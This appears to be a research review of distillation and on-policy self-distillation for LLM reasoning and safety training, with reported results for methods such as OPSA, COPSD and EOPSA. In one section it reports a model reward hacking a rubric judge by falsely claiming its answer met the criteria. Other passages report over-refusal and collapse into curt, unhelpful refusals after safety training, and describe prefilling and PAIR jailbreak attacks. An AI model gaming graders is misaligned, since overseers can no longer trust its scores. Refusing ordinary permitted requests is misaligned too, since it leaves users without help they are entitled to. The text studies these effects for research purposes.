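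With distillation from several teachers, scores on the unfamiliar tests fell by an average of 11.2 percentage points. They fell by 15.7 points with mixed reinforcement learning, the method it replaces, so distillation caused less forgetting.

The way Wang, Zhou and colleagues sorted the tests weakens this result. They called a test familiar only if all three specialists kept more than 97% of the original model's score on it, so at least one specialist had already lost at least 3% of that score on every "unfamiliar" test. A second experiment is more convincing because its teacher, the larger Qwen3-32B, beat the original 8-billion-parameter model on most tests, and the student still finished 3.7% below its starting level on the unfamiliar ones. The losses disappeared when the team combined a capable teacher with broader training data.

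They also tested whether a student could use two new skills together. After learning programming from one teacher and how to handle long documents from another, the student improved on all three tests of the separate skills, but not on programming tasks that involved long documents. This matters for agents, which often have to do both at once, and a developer who tests each specialist's area separately would miss this problem.

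### Distilling before reinforcement learning

DeepSeek distils after reinforcement learning. Two papers from autumn 2026 distil first. *Sequential Beats Joint*, from September, finds that distillation followed by reinforcement learning works better than optimising both signals together.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty suggests a possible reason. If a student maximises a reward $r$ with weight $\alpha$ while staying close to its teacher, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{teacher}}\,e^{\alpha r}$. Suppose the teacher solves a problem half the time, a correct answer earns 1, and $\alpha$ is 1. The best student then solves it 73% of the time, because beyond that rate the added penalty for moving away from the teacher would outweigh the added reward. Reinforcement learning that starts after distillation ends does not have this constraint. Xiaomi optimises both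 signals together, but it compared the combination only with each signal alone, not with distillation followed by reinforcement learning.

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) applied the reversed order to open-ended questions about health and science. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. An answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, including negative weights for serious faults, divided by the total positive weight. If a rubric assigns 5 and 3 to two good points and −2 to a fault, an answer that makes only the first point and commits the fault scores (5 − 2)/8, or 0.375.

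In the first phase, the student answers without the rubric, and a larger teacher that can see it supplies the probabilities for each next token. In the second, a judge model scores whole answers against the rubric, and GRPO trains on the scores. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter student, graded by a different judge that gave no credit for empty claims:

| Training | HealthBench | ResearchQA | RubricHub Science |
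|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.583 | 0.672 | 0.651 |
| Distillation only | 0.582 | 0.614 | 0.705 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.607 | 0.721 | 0.815 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 0.673 | 0.797 | 0.829 |

Distillation followed by reinforcement learning also performed best for the other two students. Longer SFT often left less room for later improvement, while longer distillation did not. The SFT models had become more predictable, which may have limited what they could explore.

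The SFT model also learned to cheat. On RubricHub Science, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of its answers after reinforcement learning, compared with 1.7% for the distilled model. In one answer, the model said that the text was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric, and the training judge gave it full marks. When that judge regraded the flagged answers with instructions to ignore such claims, the SFT model's average fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the distilled model's barely changed. The demonstrations may be partly responsible, since the teacher saw the rubric when writing them and a student could copy its habit of referring to the criteria.

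### Where to spend the labelled data

The two orders are compatible because they apply reinforcement learning to different models. DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to create good teachers. Wang, Shi and colleagues already have a teacher, which they use to prepare a weak student for reinforcement learning. In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) combined both uses in one pipeline and investigated where a limited supply of problems with checkable answers helps most.

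The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the student had 1.7 billion parameters. The student first learned to match the teacher's probabilities on text the teacher had written, using forward KL, and then on text it had written itself, using reverse KL.

| How the student was trained | MATH (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the student, no teacher | 75.9 | 19.8 |
| Distillation from a teacher without GRPO | 71.5 | 15.0 |
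| Distillation from a teacher trained with GRPO | 79.3 | 25.2 |
| The same, without the phase on the teacher's text | 77.6 | 23.0 |
| The same, without the phase on the student's text | 76.0 | 22.4 |
| Half the problems for the teacher, half for GRPO on the distilled student | 78.5 | 23.7 |

The same problems improved the student more when the teacher learned from them first. A larger teacher was not enough by itself, because one not trained with GRPO produced a worse student than GRPO alone. Sang and colleagues found the same ranking with a Llama student and a 70-billion-parameter teacher. The comparison uses the same labelled problems but not the same amount of computation, since training the larger teacher takes more.

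Reinforcement learning after distillation also helped. A student distilled with half the problems scored 75.4% on MATH, and GRPO on the other half raised its score to 78.5%. Further training on problems already used raised it only to 75.7%, so the gain came from new problems. But giving every problem to the teacher worked about as well, with a score of 79.3% for the 8-billion-parameter teacher. With a 14-billion-parameter teacher, the two approaches scored 78.6% and 78.7%.

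A final round of reinforcement learning is therefore most useful when a developer has fresh problems, or a reward that the teacher hasn't already learned to satisfy. For a model with more than ten teachers, it would also bring back the difficulty of training one model on many different rewards at once, which DeepSeek set out to avoid. Xiaomi proposes avoiding this by putting the merged student through specialised reinforcement learning again and using the resulting models as teachers for the next round.

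## Safety training with a prompted copy of the same model as teacher

DeepSeek used more than ten teachers to train one student, but on-policy self-distillation needs no second model. Its teacher is a copy of the student with information in its prompt that the student doesn't see, such as a worked solution or a safety instruction. The student learns to behave as if it had that information too. The method differs from context distillation only in that the student writes the training text.

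Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, used the method for mathematics. In their example, the student's prompt asks for the derivative of $3x^2+2x-5$ at $x=2$. The teacher's prompt adds the reference solution, which ends in 14, and a request to solve the problem in its own way. The student writes an answer and the teacher scores it, as in GKD. With $z$ for the solution and $\pi_0$ for the model before training, GKD's on-policy loss becomes

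$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}D\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,z,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

After 100 steps of self-distillation, Qwen3-1.7B's average on three math contests rose from 37.1% to 42.5%. GRPO reached 37.7% at its best, and SFT on the same solutions lowered the average to 35.8%. The self-distillation student wrote one answer of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO sampled eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens each. With Qwen3-8B, self-distillation scored 63.4% and GRPO 64.0%, so the accuracy advantage came mostly from the smallest model.

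Showing the teacher the solutions may explain little of the improvement. Zhao and colleagues turned Qwen3's thinking mode on for the teacher and off for the student. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the solution barely changed the teacher's probabilities, and that the thinking mode had a much larger effect on the results. The student had mainly learned to reason the way the same model already did with thinking mode on.

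That result is disappointing for mathematics but close to the goal of safety training. Many models already refuse harmful requests when instructed to, and developers want them to refuse without the instruction.

### One prompt through OPSA

Safety training often makes a model worse at reasoning, a loss known as the safety tax. Short, templated refusals are one cause. According to *Safety for Whom?* (2026), training on them can restore a model's refusals but may cost it a good deal of reasoning ability. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, try to lower this cost with a method they call OPSA. A harmful prompt goes through it as follows, with invented probabilities:

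1. The student gets a request for help breaking into a neighbour's house. Its prompt has no safety instruction, and it begins its answer with "Sure, here is how".
2. A program gives the same request and the student's answer to a frozen copy of the original model, with an instruction in front. The instruction labels the request harmful and allows only a brief refusal, without even a safer or educational version.
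3. The program compares the two models' predictions for the first token. The student gives "Sure" a probability of 0.70 and "I", the start of a refusal, 0.20. The copy gives them 0.02 and 0.90. The loss is the average of forward and reverse KL, here 1.74.
4. Further on, after "Sure, here is", the models agree more. If the student gives the next word a probability of 0.95 and the copy gives it 0.93, the loss at that position is only about 0.004.
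5. The update moves the student towards the copy at every position, but most strongly at the first token. A refusal is now more likely the next time.

Harmless prompts go through the same steps with an instruction to answer directly and add no disclaimers. OPSA therefore needs no example answers, but it needs a label on every prompt marking it as harmful or harmless. The teacher copy gets this information from the label, while the student has to learn to recognise it from the request alone.

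### Results on five models

Fu and colleagues trained five reasoning models on 40,000 prompts from SafeChain, a public safety dataset. One baseline used SFT on SafeChain's own answers, which a 70-billion-parameter model had written. ThinkSafe, the closer comparison, also uses SFT, but on answers the student wrote itself. For harmful prompts, the student was instructed to refuse, and a filter removed the unsafe answers.

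Each cell below gives the figures before safety training, after ThinkSafe and after OPSA, in that order. Harmful answers are averaged over three test sets, refusals over two sets of harmless prompts, and reasoning over five tests of mathematics, science and programming.

| Model | Harmful answers (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 / 19.0 / 15.4 | 1.7 / 14.8 / 6.4 | 51.7 / 44.3 / 48.0 |
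| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 / 13.8 / 3.9 | 0.2 / 4.6 / 11.9 | 71.4 / 67.8 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 / 1.1 / 1.9 | 0.8 / 8.1 / 6.2 | 84.0 / 83.3 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3 / 42.0 / 32.3 | 0.7 / 13.9 / 6.3 | 61.2 / 57.6 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8 / 10.0 / 8.8 | 0.3 / 8.0 / 4.1 | 73.0 / 71.1 / 71.8 |

The combined safety score is 100 minus the average of the five error rates. OPSA beat ThinkSafe on this score by 8.85 points for R1-Distill-1.5B and 5.49 for Qwen3-0.6B, but by only 0.30 for Qwen3-8B. More than half of the gain for Qwen3-0.6B came from refusing fewer harmless prompts. The average reasoning score was 3.04 points higher with OPSA than with ThinkSafe. A safety tax remained, since all five models lost between 0.6 and 11.6 points on the mathematics test MATH500.

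Fu and colleagues credit the on-policy text for these gains. But OPSA also trains on full probabilities instead of single tokens, and it has a special instruction for harmless prompts, which ThinkSafe lacks. Separating these effects would require a run with OPSA's instructions and full probabilities, but on text written by the prompted copy. Piskorz and colleagues found no general advantage for on-policy text in their experiments, which is a reason to do that run.

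A repeat by another team supports OPSA's safety gain more strongly than its smaller safety tax. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained three models with both OPSA and ThinkSafe. OPSA was again safer, resisting 88.7% of harmful prompts on Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 79.5% for ThinkSafe. But it refused more harmless prompts on all three models, and its reasoning scores were slightly lower than ThinkSafe's on both Qwen3 models. The repeat used ThinkSafe's official settings, which probably train only a small set of added weights, and this may have protected ThinkSafe's reasoning.

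### Why the first tokens matter

Fu and colleagues measured the divergence between the prompted copy and the student at each position in 500 of Qwen3-0.6B's answers to harmful prompts. The divergence peaked within the first ten tokens and faded after about 30. It was largest at openers such as "Sure" and "Certainly" and at formatting marks that begin a title. SFT gives these tokens no more weight than any others.

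A prefilling attack can test whether OPSA only teaches a model to open with different words. The attack starts the model's reasoning with a sentence that agrees to help. It succeeded in 14.3% of attempts against R1-Distill-1.5B after ThinkSafe and 3.6% after OPSA, and it never succeeded against the two larger Qwen3 models after OPSA. One likely reason is that the student's answers early in training often begin by complying, so the copy can show it how to stop complying partway through.

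OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models against PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request until it works. Better control of the first tokens doesn't help much if the student fails to recognise the request as harmful.

### Predicting which instruction will teach well

An instruction is useful to OPSA only if it changes the copy's behaviour. Fu and colleagues measure this with the teacher flip rate, the share of harmful prompts for which the instruction turns an unsafe answer into a safe one. This can be measured without any training. If a model answers 80 of 100 harmful prompts unsafely and the instruction makes 60 of those answers safe, the flip rate is 60%.

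GPT-5.5 wrote 30 candidate instructions, and Fu and colleagues trained three models with each of three. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, with only 96 harmful prompts in training:

| Instruction | Flip rate | Harmful answers on HarmBench | Harmless prompts refused on WildBenign |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mild sentence | 19% | 42% | 0% |
| Firm order to refuse | 58% | 16% | 9% |
| Firm order that lists forbidden workarounds | 66% | 9% | 19% |

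In all three models, the higher an instruction's flip rate, the fewer harmful answers the model gave after training. But this compares only three instructions, and Fu and colleagues measured the flip rate on HarmBench, which is also one of their final tests. They report no matching rise in over-refusal, but in all three models the two firm orders led to many more refusals on WildBenign than the mild sentence did. The flip rate doesn't cover harmless prompts, so it can't be used to predict these refusals.

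Developers can also choose the prompts for which an instruction matters most. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, put a written safety policy in the teacher's prompt and have a stronger model invent requests that violate it. For each request, the model writes one answer without the policy, $y_S$, and one with it, $y_T$. The score is

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{|y_S|}\log\pi_\theta(y_S\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_T|}\log\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x)$$

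If the student gives the tokens of its own answer a typical probability of 0.8 and those of the policy-guided answer 0.3, the score is 0.98. If it gives the policy-guided tokens 0.7 instead, the score is only 0.13, and the student has little to learn from the request. With a fixed training budget, choosing the highest-scoring requests instead of random ones raised a 7-billion-parameter model's resistance to one set of jailbreaks from 74% to 88%.

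### Collapse into short, cautious answers

In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the same basic method made a model much less helpful. Wen and colleagues gave the teacher a set of safety principles and trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that takes images and text. Two larger models compared its answers with the original model's. The trained model won 64.5% of comparisons on safety but only 25.0% on helpfulness. When asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the techniques and condemned them, while the trained model declined to help and offered information about sanctuaries.

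Counting refusals would have missed this decline, because the trained model complied with 96.6% of the safe requests in one test, slightly more than the original's 95.0%. OPSA's safety tests count refusals, and its instruction is to refuse briefly without offering a safer alternative, so a curt refusal of a harmful request counts as a complete success. OpenAI's training for GPT-5, by contrast, gives a bare refusal a low reward.

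The teacher wrote shorter and less varied answers when its prompt included the principles, and reverse KL then concentrated the student's outputs on those answers. The student had not copied phrases from the principles. When Wen and colleagues added forward KL at positions where the teacher's predictions were uncertain, the helpfulness win rate recovered to 45.9%, but the safety win rate fell to 50.8%, almost level with the original model.

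Their explanation is geometric. A worked solution gives the student a target to approach, while safety principles mostly mark a region to avoid. Suppose that risk and expressiveness are two directions in the model's internal space, with an overlap $\rho$ between −1 and 1. A push of strength $g$ against risk then changes them by

$$v_{\text{risk}}=-\frac{g}{1-\rho^2},\qquad v_{\text{expressiveness}}=\frac{\rho\,g}{1-\rho^2}$$

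If $\rho$ is −0.5, removing one unit of risk reduces expressiveness by half a unit. The derivation shows how safety pressure could shorten answers, but it assumes a negative overlap without explaining why the overlap should be negative.

The content of the privileged text also matters. In *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?*, Deng, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave an untrained Qwen3-VL-4B teacher notes on what each user probably intended. Existing notes, which often guessed at bad motives, raised the share of answers that opened with a refusal from 12.9% to 45.0%. With notes that kept to the evidence and admitted uncertainty, that share was 12.1%, and the share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 25.0% to 41.7%.

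### COPSD: preparing the teacher with SFT

Wen and colleagues' remedy, COPSD, adds a supervised phase:

1. A copy of the model learns by SFT with the safety principles in its prompt. For ordinary questions, the target is the model's own original answer. For safety questions, stronger models write the answers, judge models filter them, and the original model rewrites them. The selected answers have about the same range of lengths as the originals.
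2. This copy becomes the teacher. The student writes answers without the principles and learns from the teacher's token probabilities.

| Qwen3-VL-4B | Safety wins (%) | Helpfulness wins (%) | Safe answers, VLGuard (%) | Safe requests answered, VLGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.0 | 50.0 | 70.4 | 95.0 |
| Teacher with principles, no SFT | 64.5 | 25.0 | 91.7 | 96.6 |
| GRPO | 63.8 | 50.7 | 95.1 | 51.8 |
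| COPSD | 77.8 | 81.3 | 81.1 | 94.8 |

The prepared teacher prevented the collapse, but the student gave fewer safe answers on VLGuard than one trained without the SFT phase. The model's score on a visual mathematics test fell from 74.8 to 72.7 after COPSD, compared with 57.3 after GRPO. When Wen and colleagues left the model's own answers out of the SFT data, the score fell to 64.6. With five passes over the SFT data instead of two, the safety win rate dropped to 55.7%. Stronger models wrote some of the demonstrations, so COPSD's gains don't come only from the model's own behaviour.

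### EOPSA: training on 2% of the tokens

EOPSA keeps the teacher unchanged but trains on fewer of its corrections. Liu, Sun and colleagues found two problems with training on every token.

First, the teacher loses influence as an unsafe answer grows longer. When the student wrote the opening and the teacher finished the answer, the share of safe results fell steeply as the opening got longer. Li and colleagues' teachers similarly lost their advantage late in long mathematics answers. EOPSA therefore starts with answers of at most 128 tokens and allows longer ones only when the teacher can make at least 75% of them safe. In one run, the limit rose to 1,024 tokens after 50 steps.

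The second fault is that most corrections have little to do with safety. About 8% of tokens carried 80% of the divergence, and 71% of those tokens reflected differences in style, grammar or subject matter. (Zhao and colleagues had a similar problem in mathematics and capped the contribution of each possible token.) EOPSA trains only where the teacher's preferred word marks a turn towards caution, such as "But" where the student would write "First", or where either model's preferred word concerns risk, such as "illegal". A language model prepares the lists of these words before training.

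On Qwen3-1.7B, EOPSA trained on about 7 tokens per answer, compared with 797 for OPSA. The resulting model resisted 91.2% of harmful prompts and refused 6.2% of harmless ones, compared with 88.7% and 10.6% for OPSA. Its average reasoning score was 61.7%, compared with 59.9% for OPSA and 62.8% for the original model. On a 7-billion-parameter model, however, EOPSA refused slightly more harmless prompts than OPSA.

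In a test that kept the number of training tokens the same, the safety score depended on which tokens were chosen. Training on a random 2% gave a score of 80.4%, training on the 2% with the largest divergence gave 85.3%, and training on the tokens EOPSA selects gave 90.0%.

### Does OPSA still have two phases?

OPSA has only the second phase, with no new demonstrations beforehand. It relies on an earlier first phase in which its models learned to follow instructions. A model that had only been pretrained might continue the text of a safety instruction instead of following it, and its flip rate would then be close to zero.

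The reverse KL half of OPSA's loss also fits the earlier derivation of distillation as RLHF. The copy without the instruction is the reference model, and the reward is how much adding the instruction raises the log-probability of a response.

COPSD restores the order of the two phases, although its SFT trains the teacher, not the student. Deng and colleagues run both kinds of training at once, usually with eight self-distillation examples and two ordinary demonstrations per step.

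### What a model can learn from its own prompted behaviour

A prompted copy can teach a model to do by default what it already does when instructed, and the student can become safer than its teacher. Attacks on Wu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 31.5% of the time before training, or 19.3% with the safety policy in the prompt. After training, they succeeded 7.0% of the time without the policy. The teacher was a running average of the student, so it improved during training. EOPSA kept its teacher fixed, but training still improved the student's safety 1.37 times as much as the instruction had improved the teacher's on Qwen3-1.7B, though only 1.03 times as much on Qwen3-4B.

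In a version without EOPSA's token selection, replacing the teacher with the current student every 100 steps raised safety from 83.5% to 91.6% but lowered the reasoning average from 60.5% to 55.4%. The instruction's side effects probably build up because each new teacher is a student that has already learned them.

The method works much less well if the prompt doesn't bring out the right behaviour. For R1-Distill-1.5B, the best of the three instructions changed the answer from harmful to safe for only 54% of harmful prompts, and the model still gave harmful answers to 32% after OPSA. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the model must already have the ability that the instruction activates.

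Teaching new skills this way is harder still. Adhinarta and colleagues tested a related method for programming, in which the teacher's prompt includes one of the student's successful programs and any error messages. On problems absent from training, the scores of three models fell by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points, while GRPO raised them by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6. The self-distilled models had improved on the training problems, so they had learned those solutions without getting better at programming in general.

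The teacher can also be a separate model with safety training that the student lacks. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher whose pretraining included safety data and a student of the same size with ordinary pretraining. On-policy distillation transferred more of the teacher's resistance to attacks than training the student on the teacher's text did, and it largely preserved the student's usefulness.

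Most of these experiments used models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, but EOPSA was tested on Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion. Resistance to harmful prompts rose from 79.6% to 99.2% on the 14-billion model and from 74.0% to 99.7% on the 32-billion model, while reasoning scores fell by about half a point or less. However, refusals of harmless prompts also rose, from 1.6% to 6.6% on the smaller model and from 1.4% to 7.4% on the larger. Liu, Sun and colleagues report no results for competing methods at those sizes. A larger model may follow the teacher's instruction more reliably, but it may also need the training less, as OPSA's 0.30-point advantage on Qwen3-8B suggests.
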